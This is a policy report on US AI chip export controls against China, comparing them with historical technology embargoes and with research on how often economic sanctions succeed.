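Governments are spending on domestic AI capacity. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in February 2025, and India approved a national AI programme of about $1.25 billion in March 2024. Both came before the June 2026 order, and India's also came before the AI Diffusion Rule. Both programmes also have industrial aims, such as creating jobs and supporting local languages, so only part of the spending could be a reaction to American controls. Chatham House thinks that unpredictable American policy has strengthened the case for such spending.

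Some countries may turn to China instead. Xi has offered developing countries an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Open Chinese models make the offer of an open-source community credible, but the cloud platform is more doubtful while Chinese firms are paying triple for servers and renting capacity abroad.

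### Agreement on AI safety

Controls could hinder a safety agreement if they convince Beijing that Washington only wants to hold China back. Any American proposal to limit AI would then look like another embargo. Controls could also help, because the United States could offer chips in return for inspections or shared safety rules. The talks of autumn 2026 give a little evidence on both arguments.

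On 20 September Bessent proposed that the United States and China warn each other about serious AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip controls out of these talks. Within a week the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which do not limit what developers may build. The statements are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

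By 17 November the next session of the U.S.-China AI talks was still due, and details of who would run the channel and what would happen after an alert had not been made public, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Commerce Department had announced the remote-access rule on 16 November. Even so, when Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

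Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). In November 2024, two years after the main chip controls began, Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

So the controls have not prevented modest agreements. But an incident channel requires little of either side, and a more demanding agreement, such as a cap on training with foreign inspectors in data centres, would test the relationship much harder. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of safety talks had probably fallen since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She thought the main obstacle was that Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom it could talk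 to. That fight, however, was partly about chip controls.

The idea that controls provide leverage has less support. In September, the United States did not offer chips in exchange for safety commitments. Trump later suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, but only because they would no longer be the most advanced, so China could hardly earn this concession by making its AI safer.

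A lead in AI may also make the leading country less willing to agree to limits. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," Trump said after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at a year or more, well above the four to eight months that most tests suggest. He also said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", though some people who want controls for safety reasons hope a lead will let American developers slow down when a model looks dangerous. A later president could decide to slow down, but so far the White House has treated the lead as a reason to keep going.

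### Exposure to a wider chip shortage

A dispute over AI chips could grow into one over chips in general. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. It modelled a disruption in Taiwan and a decoupling, using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. The tables can trace chips through the economy to the many industries that use them without buying them directly. A delivery company, for instance, needs vans, and van makers need chips.

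The ratio favours Washington if both sides threaten a wider cut-off, since the same shock would hurt China more. That exposure also gives Beijing a reason to fund domestic chip plants even when they lose money. The ratio doesn't show that American losses would be small. It is a model's estimate of a crisis that has not happened, so it cannot be counted as a cost of the current controls.

### What has actually been measured

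Only the losses to suppliers have been measured well, and the best study mostly covers the years before the AI chip rules. China's retaliation is well documented, but its cost to manufacturers and its influence on American decisions are much less certain. Foreign suppliers' gains have been estimated from company accounts, but the evidence that American controls led to sovereign-AI budgets is mainly timing and government statements. Claims about the effect on AI safety agreements still rest almost entirely on argument, and will until a government offers to trade chips for a safety commitment or refuses such a commitment because of the controls.

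## Earlier embargoes on technology

Since the late 1940s, governments have tried to withhold computers, machine tools, encryption software and nuclear equipment from their rivals. Several of these embargoes lasted for decades, long enough to show what replaced the withheld goods. AI chip controls are only four years old and can't yet show this. The older embargoes also show how hard it is to separate an embargo's effect from the target's own weaknesses.

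### How CoCom worked

The United States and its allies kept militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they founded in 1949 and dissolved in 1994. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO, and no treaty bound them. Their officials met in Paris to agree on lists of banned items, which each government then enforced at home. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* traces how the members came to cooperate.

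According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), the lists covered computers and software, telecommunications, metalworking machines and power equipment. A member could ask for an exception if an item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach a military user. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions each year. Under one of them, the American company Bryant Grinder sold the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings. The sale probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

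American officials also widened what they wanted to control. In 1976 the Bucy Report, written for the Defense Department, argued that the West should protect manufacturing know-how more than finished products. The United States similarly extended its controls in the 2020s from AI chips to the tools for making them. The Bucy Report even recommended controls on computers for ordinary commercial use, arguing that they would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology.

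Lind and Mastanduno think a longer control list weakens an embargo, because allies lose more trade and officials have more licences to check. In their account, CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was narrow. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the early lists even included typewriters, and that only the United States controlled what buyers did with its goods after the sale.

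### Why Soviet computers fell behind

Soviet computing started close to the frontier. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) describes a machine that Soviet engineers had working in 1951, two years after the first British computer of the same type. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production. Soviet engineers reached this point even though the CoCom embargo was already in place.

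The gap opened over the next 15 years, and Goodman attributes much of it to Soviet choices. Soviet engineers favoured analogue computers, which suited scientific calculation. Planners saw little need for computers for handling business records, the use that drove the American industry. The Soviet armed forces could have insisted on better computers but chose not to. Over about 15 years, Soviet factories made a combined total of perhaps 3,000 of their most important early model, the M-20, and its transistor-based version, the M-220. IBM built more than 14,000 computers of a single series between 1960 and 1963.

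The Soviet bloc later copied IBM's System/360 in a joint project called Ryad. Its engineers reproduced the instructions the computer could execute and the way its parts exchanged data, but designed their own circuits. Their machines could therefore run IBM's software, which had taken tens of thousands of person-years to write. Goodman saw no effective way to keep that software from the bloc, because thousands of IBM customers around the world had it and some Eastern European buyers had acquired it legally. Even so, the bloc took as long to copy the system as IBM had taken to create it.

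Many Soviet users got little out of the machines. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union was producing more computers than it could support, and a repair that would take hours or days in the United States could take a year. An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan ran its computer for three hours a day instead of the expected 15 because it overheated in a room without air conditioning. Galeev and Sastry report that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all tried to get the same IBM computer. Merton reports in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that years after Xerox sold the Soviets 4,000 photocopiers, 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand.

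The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes how the Soviets struggled to use technology they had been able to buy. A Japanese company sold them a complete factory for plated-wire memory, a type that could survive nuclear radiation, along with documents detailed enough to build more such plants. The factory, in Yerevan, could make 120 million bits of memory a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, under 5 per cent of capacity, because Soviet metals were of poor quality. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the year it handed over the plant.

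### How much of the lag the embargo explains

American officials made several estimates of how far the Soviets were behind, and they don't agree.

| Source of the estimate | Technology | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the Pentagon's export control effort, 1978 | Electronics | 2 to 5 years |
| Defense Department | Microelectronics, mid-1970s | 10 to 12 years |
| Defense Department | Microelectronics, mid-1980s | 4 to 6 years |
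| CIA, 1985 | Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| CIA, 1985 | High-performance magnetic storage | More than 10 years |
| CIA, 1986 | Semiconductor industry | 8 to 9 years |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The CIA based its 1985 figures on when each side first delivered products that did the same job. It said that counting quantity and quality would add at least several years to the gap. Western and Japanese companies shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

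The CIA's list of nine reasons for the Soviet lag in computers included rigid planning, excessive secrecy, production quotas and poor customer support, but not export controls. Merton reports that the agency's 1986 study called export controls only "possibly" a factor in the semiconductor gap. In the 1985 report, however, the CIA also expected that complete factories or detailed production knowledge from abroad could narrow a particular gap, at least temporarily. This is a reason to withhold such factories and knowledge even from a country that uses technology badly.

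The Soviets also obtained a great deal of what CoCom denied them. A source inside the KGB gave the West the Farewell papers, which, according to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, show that Soviet collectors met more than 3,500 requests for hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980. By the Soviets' own estimate, about 70 per cent of the items were under Western security controls. The proportion was much the same in the next five years, although the controls had become stricter. The stricter controls may still have reduced the total number of items obtained, since the total could fall while the proportion stayed constant.

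The Defense Department used the same papers to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics by about six years within a decade. If so, leaks shortened the lead by more than the controls had helped to add, by the estimate of the official who headed the Pentagon's control effort. But the department was campaigning for tighter controls and so had a reason to stress the leaks, and the official was assessing his own programme.

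A study of East Germany offers better evidence that leaked technology could help a planned economy. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) summarises a statistical model in which the productivity gap with West Germany would have been over 13 per cent larger without East German industrial espionage between 1972 and 1989. Withholding technology from planned economies therefore probably did them some harm.

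Two defenders of CoCom, Marc DeVore and Olena Tregub, credit it with keeping cutting-edge electronics from the Soviets in the 1970s and 1980s, in an article that Euromaidan Press relays in *Export controls need Cold War-style overhaul to stop weapons tech flow* (2025). They think the resulting technology gap helped persuade Moscow to sign arms agreements and give up control of Eastern Europe. Galeev and Sastry also conclude that CoCom broadly worked, despite all its enforcement failures.

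The claim that CoCom held back Soviet technology is more plausible for weapons than for the wider economy. The Soviet military got the best engineers and equipment first, so it could use a smuggled machine, and denying it one could cause a significant delay. An ordinary ministry that left its computers idle would have gained much less from free trade. Lind and Mastanduno cite the economist Philip Hanson, who judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. CoCom may have added a few years to the lag in military electronics, but most of the lag in computing would probably have appeared without it.

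### The submarine propellers

The best-known breach of CoCom took place in 1983 and 1984, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviets milling machines that could shape very smooth propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls, and the equipment went to a shipyard in Leningrad. Propellers cut on such machines make less noise, so NATO found Soviet submarines harder to track. Galeev and Sastry explain that Norway's trade ministry recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, while Japan's recorded the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict.

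*The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA analyst's account, shows how slowly the allies responded. American intelligence learned of the sale in 1986, and Washington raised it with Tokyo. Tokyo denied the allegation then, again that December and again in early 1987, and admitted the violation only that summer. A Tokyo court later convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, the charges covered parts and software supplied after the sale of eight milling machines, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale itself had passed.

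Nobody has established how much the breach cost the West. The Pentagon estimated that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion. Merton rejects a later estimate of $30 billion because it was based on the assumption that the United States would have to replace its whole nuclear submarine fleet. Toshiba claimed that the Soviets already had French equipment for the same work. Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba had turned the Soviets down before it learned that French companies were selling them similar machines. If the French machines were good enough, the Soviets might have got quieter submarines without Toshiba.

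The Toshiba case, often cited as a warning about AI chips, involved tools that are useful in much smaller numbers. Eight milling machines can shape propellers for a whole fleet. A single server uses eight AI chips, and a Chinese developer needs tens of thousands to train a leading model, so the harm from smuggling grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips smuggled. An advanced lithography machine is a closer parallel to Toshiba's tools because it can print chips for years.

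### Supercomputers for India and China

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a large supercomputer from the American company Cray. The US government feared that Indian engineers would use it for missile and nuclear work, and agreed to sell only a smaller model for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build a domestic supercomputer. The centre unveiled the PARAM 8000 in 1991, about four years after the refusal.

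The PARAM reached high speeds by combining many cheap processors. With 256 of them, it peaked at about a billion calculations a second, roughly twice the peak of the Cray India had wanted. The processors were British, and nobody had stopped India from buying them. A 1998 PARAM used American ones. India had therefore built a substitute for the embargoed computer without learning to make the processors, its most difficult component.

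A Cray had a few very fast processors sharing one memory, so it could run existing scientific programs with modest changes. To use the PARAM, programmers had to divide their work into many pieces and manage the messages between them, which suited some problems much better than others. India's weather forecasters continued to rely on their imported Cray. By 1991 Cray was also selling much faster machines than the one India had matched.

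China faced a similar refusal in 2015, when the United States stopped Intel from supplying new processors for Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. In June 2016 China announced Sunway TaihuLight, which used 40,960 Chinese-designed processors and took first place in the TOP500 ranking. Its designers had started work well before the refusal, and an earlier Sunway computer had used Chinese processors in 2011. The embargo can't have created a machine that appeared 14 months later, although the designers may have received more support because of it.

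TOP500 ranks computers by how fast they solve a large set of equations, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little movement of data. A second test, HPCG, needs much more data from memory and better resembles many scientific programs. In June 2016, the two tests ranked the two machines in opposite orders.

| Test | Tianhe-2, with Intel chips | TaihuLight, with Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
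| TOP500 ranking test | 33.9 | 93.0 |
| HPCG | 0.58 | 0.37 |

TaihuLight was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the ranking test but about a third slower on HPCG, because its processors had slow memory. It was still useful for science, and teams who rewrote their software for it won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award, in 2016 and 2017. The upgrade of Tianhe-2 came two to three years late, with Chinese accelerators in place of the Intel ones.

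According to Lind and Mastanduno, China's National University of Defense Technology, which built Tianhe-2, also kept obtaining Intel's Xeon processors despite the refusal. Gregory Allen, an analyst they quote, calls the ban "completely ineffective" at stopping sales through shell companies.

Export controls may speed up innovation in the target country. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, a statistical study of Chinese firms after a 2007 American rule restricted exports of civilian goods with military uses. However, more innovation doesn't necessarily make up for the lost imports, and the 2007 rule was much narrower than the controls on AI chips.

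### Encryption software

Until the late 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a military technology. An encryption program scrambles a message with a secret key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys that an attacker must try. American companies could generally export only software with 40-bit keys, while selling 128-bit versions at home. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found such a key in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

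US export controls could not keep stronger encryption software inside the country. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. His supporters later printed the source code in books, which the law treated differently from software, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. In January 2000, the government allowed companies to sell ordinary consumer products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

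These controls mostly affected people whom Washington did not want to weaken. A foreign government or a careful criminal could get strong encryption within days, but ordinary customers abroad used whatever came with their browser, so many had weak protection for several years. Some websites kept supporting the old export-grade keys long afterwards, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit this to read supposedly secure traffic.

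Published AI models are just as easy to copy, but someone has to manufacture every AI chip.

### Nuclear centrifuges

Governments have also tried to keep other countries from making fuel for nuclear weapons. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. One of the most important controlled items is the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the uranium isotope needed for a bomb from the heavier, more common one. A basic centrifuge separates very little, so a country needs roughly 5,000 to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year.

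R. Scott Kemp argued in *International Security* in 2014 that supply controls could not reliably stop countries from building centrifuges to enrich uranium. He examined centrifuge programmes in 20 countries and found that small teams with modest resources had often built working machines without much foreign help. The basic design dates from the 1950s, and ordinary machine tools have improved greatly since then. Kemp concluded that many developing countries could now build such centrifuges, and that efforts against proliferation should focus more on whether they want to.

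The history of countries that sought nuclear weapons gives some support to the view that embargoes can slow a weapons programme. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya all turned to foreign designs, parts or experts, which suggests that working alone was hard. Iran began its programme in 1985 and did not enrich uranium at its Natanz site until 2006, even with help from a Pakistani smuggling network. Libya bought thousands of components but gave up in 2003 without a working plant. Intelligence agencies could also track foreign purchases, and in October 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

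Bad management could also explain these delays. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argued that leaders in states with weak institutions often ruin their own nuclear projects by interfering with the scientists. The Soviet computer industry had similar trouble. Kemp's evidence shows that a competent team can build a basic centrifuge, but it doesn't show that every government can assemble such a team and then make thousands of machines.

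Centrifuges also differ from chips in that an old design is still good enough. A country that masters a 1960s centrifuge design can make material for a bomb, but an AI developer who matches the chips of 2020 is still far behind rivals with newer ones.

### Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and more than 30 other governments barred exports of advanced chips and many other electronics to it. These governments included Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so the ban covered nearly every maker of advanced chips. Russia had little domestic production to replace the imports. Its best-known processor designers, Baikal and MCST, relied on TSMC to make their chips, and TSMC stopped supplying them.

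Russia could still buy Western chips from resellers. In a January 2024 report, the Kyiv School of Economics and a group of sanctions experts tracked goods that Ukraine and its allies consider important on the battlefield, including many kinds of chips. Russia imported $8.8 billion of these goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 per cent less than before the controls. Much of the trade had moved to sellers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

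The dollar total understates the effect, because Russia was paying more. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies estimated that between 2021 and 2024 Chinese exporters raised the prices of controlled goods by 87 per cent for Russian buyers, and by 9 per cent for other customers. If that increase applied to everything in the Kyiv count, Russia's purchases would have fallen to about half of their earlier quantity:

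0.90 ÷ 1.87 ≈ 0.48

This is only a rough illustration, because the price estimate covers goods from China and a slightly later period, and some buyers may have switched to better products.

AI hardware has reached Russia too. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers, worth about $300 million, there between April and August. Each holds eight AI processors, for a total of about 8,900. That would be a useful addition for one Russian company, but it equals about 0.3 per cent of the compute ChinaTalk estimates Chinese developers have.

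The effect on Russian AI is harder to measure. German Gref, the head of Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat models, said in 2023 that graphics processors were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace. Russian developers have since used Chinese models that anyone can download. The internet company Yandex said in 2025 that it had started training one of its main models from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, and T-Bank has also built models on Qwen. This saves them most of the compute needed to train a model from scratch, but it leaves them dependent on what Chinese developers choose to publish. Russian companies were already well behind American ones before 2022, so the embargo alone does not explain their current lag.

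### Which embargoes caused the longest delays

The table compares the cases with the controls on AI chips. The last column gives the delay or total lag, and in most cases the embargo explains only part of it.

| Case | Suppliers | Ease of copying | Technical change | Target's industrial base | Delay or lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computers | Mostly CoCom members | Software easy, hardware hard | Fast | Large, but poor at using new technology | 3 to over 10 years |
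| Indian supercomputers | Very few for the whole machine, more for processors | Moderate | Fast | Small but skilled | About 4 years |
| Chinese supercomputers | Few | Hard | Fast | Strong | 2 to 3 years for one machine |
| Encryption | Many | Very easy | Slow | Hardly mattered | Almost none for determined users |
| Nuclear centrifuges | Many for parts | Moderate | Slow for basic designs | Varied | Disputed, about 20 years in Iran |
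| Russian electronics | Few makers, many resellers | Hard | Fast | Weak in chips | Not measured |
| AI chips for China | A handful | Hard | Very fast | Strong | About 5 years in chipmaking, months in AI models |

Delays were longest where the target country had trouble using technology even after obtaining it. This was true of the Soviet Union and probably of Libya, but it is not true of China. Lind and Mastanduno point out that Chinese companies have absorbed foreign technology well enough to dominate the markets for solar panels and batteries. In this respect, the Soviet case probably makes embargoes look more effective than they would be against China.

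An embargo's success also depends on how easily the product can be copied. Export controls on encryption failed because anyone could reproduce the software. AI chips are among the hardest controlled products to copy, because making them requires a factory that China has been struggling to build.

Having few suppliers also helps an embargo, provided they act together. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, find that exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose after the United States restricted its own. CoCom had the same problem with French machine tools. AI chips have few enough makers to control, but Russia's experience suggests that resellers can multiply even when the ban covers every manufacturer.

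Fast technical change forces an embargoed country to keep catching up, but it also makes a given technical gap look smaller when measured in time. SMIC brought out a 5-nanometre-class process about five years after TSMC, which is close to the Soviet lag in microprocessors in 1985. Chinese AI models are only four to eight months behind the frontier. But if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it nearly quadruples in six months. When chip performance doubled every two years, the same improvement took about four years. A lag of a few months in AI can therefore be as large a technical gap as a lag of several years was in the Cold War.

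Three of the four features make the controls on AI chips more likely to succeed, while the fourth, China's industrial strength, makes success less likely. Six earlier cases are too few to show how much each feature matters, especially as several of the features tend to occur together. The delays are also measured in different ways, and two of the cases concern a single machine. Historians may have paid more attention to embargoes that failed, because a breach like Toshiba's leaves a better record than a sale that never happened.

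## What sanctions and blacklists have achieved

An embargo can slow a rival without changing its mind, but coercion works only if the target decides that giving in will harm it less than holding out. Estimates of how often economic pressure succeeds in coercing its target range from about 4 to 56 per cent, mostly because researchers count different things.

### How often targets give in

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, studied 174 episodes that began between 1914 and 2000. They gave each one two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the government behind the sanctions got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. Multiplying the marks gives the score:

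success score = policy result × sanctions contribution

An episode counts as a success if its two marks, multiplied together, come to at least 9. The highest mark is 4, so an episode needs at least 3 on both. If a government got everything it wanted but its sanctions contributed little, the episode therefore counts as a failure. Some episodes had several targets, goals or phases and produced more than one observation, so there are 204 observations in total, of which 70 (34 per cent) were successes.

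The marks are judgements. Hufbauer and colleagues describe a contribution mark of 3, the lowest that can count towards a success, as "substantial" in one chapter and "modest" in another.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined an earlier edition of the data, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five of the 40, or about 4 per cent of all cases.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
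|---|---|
| Direct or indirect force settled the dispute | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the concession | 8 |
| Not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| Impossible to determine | 3 |
| Genuine success | 5 |

Hufbauer and colleagues credit sanctions with a success even when military force also contributed, whereas Pape asked whether sanctions can work without force. The 2007 edition of the Hufbauer study gives his objection some support, since seven of the nine successes against antagonistic targets also involved force or the threat of it, including both world wars. Hufbauer's co-author Kimberly Ann Elliott disputed Pape's recoding of the cases, and he defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Pape's question is more useful for AI, because the United States has not threatened to attack China over its AI development.

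Pape would not have counted the chip controls as sanctions, however. He used the term "strategic embargo" for denying a rival specific critical goods to delay its military progress. The low success rate he found for sanctions is a reason to doubt that economic pressure will change Beijing's policies, but it is not evidence that withholding chips fails to delay Chinese developers.

A larger dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), also includes threats that no government carried out. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. The success rate depends heavily on how one defines success and counts the 388 cases with no known outcome.

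| Definition of success | Unknown outcomes count as failures | Known outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Target gave in, partly or fully | 27% | 38% |
| Target gave in, or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 41% | 56% |
| Coders thought the sender did better than the target | 32% | 44% |

Nearly half of the TIES cases are pure trade disputes, which Pape leaves out. A government may lower a tariff under pressure and still refuse to give up a weapons programme, so the higher success rates in TIES are a poor guide to disputes over national security.

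### Why imposed sanctions are the hard cases

Most studies look at sanctions that governments imposed, which biases their findings towards failure. A target that expects to lose more from sanctions than from complying has good reason to give in when threatened. In a hypothetical example, 40 of 100 threatened governments give in at once. The other 60 face sanctions, and 12 of them later give in. A researcher who studied only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 20 per cent, although threats or sanctions worked in 52 of the 100 cases.

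Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, sets out a theory of why governments impose sanctions. Sanctions cost both sides money, so both would do better to reach the same agreement before sanctions begin. If each side knew how determined the other was, and they could divide the disputed issue in any proportion, no government would need to impose sanctions. Governments impose them when one side misjudges the other's determination, or when the issue cannot be divided and the target fears that a concession now will weaken it in later disputes.

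Drezner found only five cases in the older Hufbauer data that ended with a threat, four of them recorded as complete successes. Five cases are too few to prove much, so he also examined American pressure over trade, labour and environmental rules, where threats are easier to observe. Many of these disputes ended before sanctions began, and the targets in them conceded significantly more than targets that were sanctioned.

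The TIES totals allow a rough check. With negotiated settlements included, 262 of the successes came at the threat stage and 314 after sanctions began:

threat only: 262 ÷ 567 ≈ 46%

sanctions imposed: 314 ÷ 845 ≈ 37%

The gap is in the direction Drezner predicts but is fairly small. Selection hides some successes, but economic pressure would probably still be unreliable if they were counted.

Nuclear weapons offer a closer comparison with AI than trade disputes do. Besides controlling the supply of nuclear equipment, the United States has threatened sanctions against countries that try to build a bomb. Using data from 1950 to 2000, Miller (2014) concluded in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible by writing it into law, sanctions have deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have failed to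 stop those already under way. Countries that relied on the United States for trade and security had the most to lose. The governments that went ahead anyway were mostly isolated, so sanctions had little force against them.

South Korea and Taiwan show how this dependence works. Both gave up plans for nuclear reprocessing plants in the mid-1970s after fairly mild American pressure, according to Hufbauer and colleagues. Both relied on the United States for protection, so the pressure had more effect than its economic cost alone would suggest.

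If AI is similar, sanctions came too late to deter China, which already has a large AI industry and several developers within months of the frontier. They might work better on countries that have not yet started. For example, if the United States and China ever agreed to cap training runs, a shared threat of sanctions could discourage a smaller country from building a data centre to exceed the cap. Miller's evidence suggests that the threat would have to come before the country had invested much.

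### The promise to stop

A threat also has to include a believable promise of relief. In simplified form, a target gives in if:

(p − q) × c > v

Whether a target should give in to a threat of sanctions depends partly on how much complying reduces its risk of being sanctioned. Suppose it would lose 10 from sanctions and 4 from complying, and has an 80 per cent chance of being sanctioned if it refuses. Refusing then means an expected loss of 8. If complying is certain to bring relief, the target loses only 4 and should give in. If it still has a 50 per cent chance of being sanctioned after complying, its expected loss from complying is 9, so it should refuse.

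CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), also by Miller, argues that the United States has made its promises of sanctions relief less credible. Iraq dismantled its unconventional weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but heavy sanctions stayed in place and the United States later invaded. Libya gave up its programmes in exchange for relief, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. The Trump administration reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 despite evidence that Iran was keeping to its nuclear agreement.

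The United States has made little attempt to promise China that it would lift the chip controls in return for a change in AI policy, and it has not told Beijing what change would be enough. If nothing China does about AI affects its access to chips, the controls give it no reason to restrain its developers, however much economic harm they cause.

### Demanding that China stop

The United States could still explicitly demand that China stop developing advanced AI. The table compares that demand with the record of earlier sanctions. The figures for allied support come from TIES and use its strict definition of success, while the rest come from Hufbauer and colleagues.

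| Feature | Earlier record | The demand on China |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the demand | 51% success for modest demands, 30% for major policy changes other than military ones or a change of regime | Major |
| Relations beforehand | 46% with friendly targets, 33% with neutral ones, 19% with antagonistic ones | Neutral at best |
| Target's government | 47% against democracies, 28% against autocracies | Autocracy |
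| Trade dependence, for major policy changes | Sender had 34% of the target's trade in successes, 24% in failures | About 10% |
| Allied support | 51% with several senders, 31% with one | Partial |

China looks like a difficult target on nearly every count. Among sanctions that sought major policy changes, Hufbauer and colleagues recorded no successes against antagonistic targets and a 9 per cent success rate against autocracies. Autocracies are often also rivals, so multiplying these figures as if they were independent would be wrong. Their own regressions do not confirm several of the patterns, although they do support the importance of the goal and of the cost to the target.

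Successful sanctions in this group cost the target an average of 5.5 per cent of its national income, compared with 0.7 per cent for failed ones. For China, 5.5 per cent would be about $1 trillion a year, more than twice Nvidia's annualised worldwide revenue in late 2026. A chip shortage can cost an economy more than the price of the chips, but losses on that scale would probably require a much wider break in trade and finance, which would also be very expensive for the United States.

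China's size makes any forecast from these cases less certain. In the median case, the side imposing sanctions had an economy about 105 times as large as its target's, while the American economy is only about one and a half times as large as China's. Success rates did not vary much with relative size, but few of the cases resemble a contest between two economies this large.

Rivalry would make concessions harder still. *The Sanctions Paradox*, an earlier book by Drezner, argues that governments expecting frequent conflict use sanctions more often but get smaller concessions from them, because the target worries that its rival will exploit whatever it gives up. Advanced AI is an extreme example, since Chinese leaders could reasonably fear that stopping first would put China at a military disadvantage for years.

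Smaller demands are more likely to succeed, but only if relations with the target are good enough. Modest demands succeeded 68 per cent of the time against neutral targets and 13 per cent against antagonistic ones. A request to report AI accidents or share safety tests would count as modest. Pressure to accept one might help if relations were more like those at the summits of autumn 2026, but hurt if they were more like those during the mineral dispute a year earlier.

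### When a blacklist had a clear demand

Blacklists can coerce companies as well as governments, and a company may be much less able to resist. In April 2018 the United States barred American suppliers from dealing with ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, after finding that it had lied about punishing staff involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. By July it had paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American compliance monitors, and the United States then lifted the ban.

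ZTE survived because it was able to meet the US demands. Trump had also intervened on its behalf during trade talks with Xi, so meeting those demands was not the only reason it got relief. The case still shows how effective a ban can be against a firm that depends on the banned supplies and is allowed to pay for relief.

Companies on the Entity List rarely have a clear way off it. They can apply for removal, but BIS normally lists a company for what it has done or might do, without specifying what would get it removed. The listings of Chinese AI companies were therefore closer to denying them technology, or punishing them, than to bargaining with them.

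### SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek

In October 2019 BIS listed eight Chinese technology companies over their alleged part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. They included SenseTime and Megvii, which develop facial recognition, and iFlytek, which specialises in speech recognition. The listings restricted the companies' access to American goods and technology but left large gaps, including for goods made abroad, such as the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. BIS did not apply its stricter rule on foreign-made goods to these three companies until October 2022. But in March 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips and that SenseTime was buying restricted parts through intermediaries.

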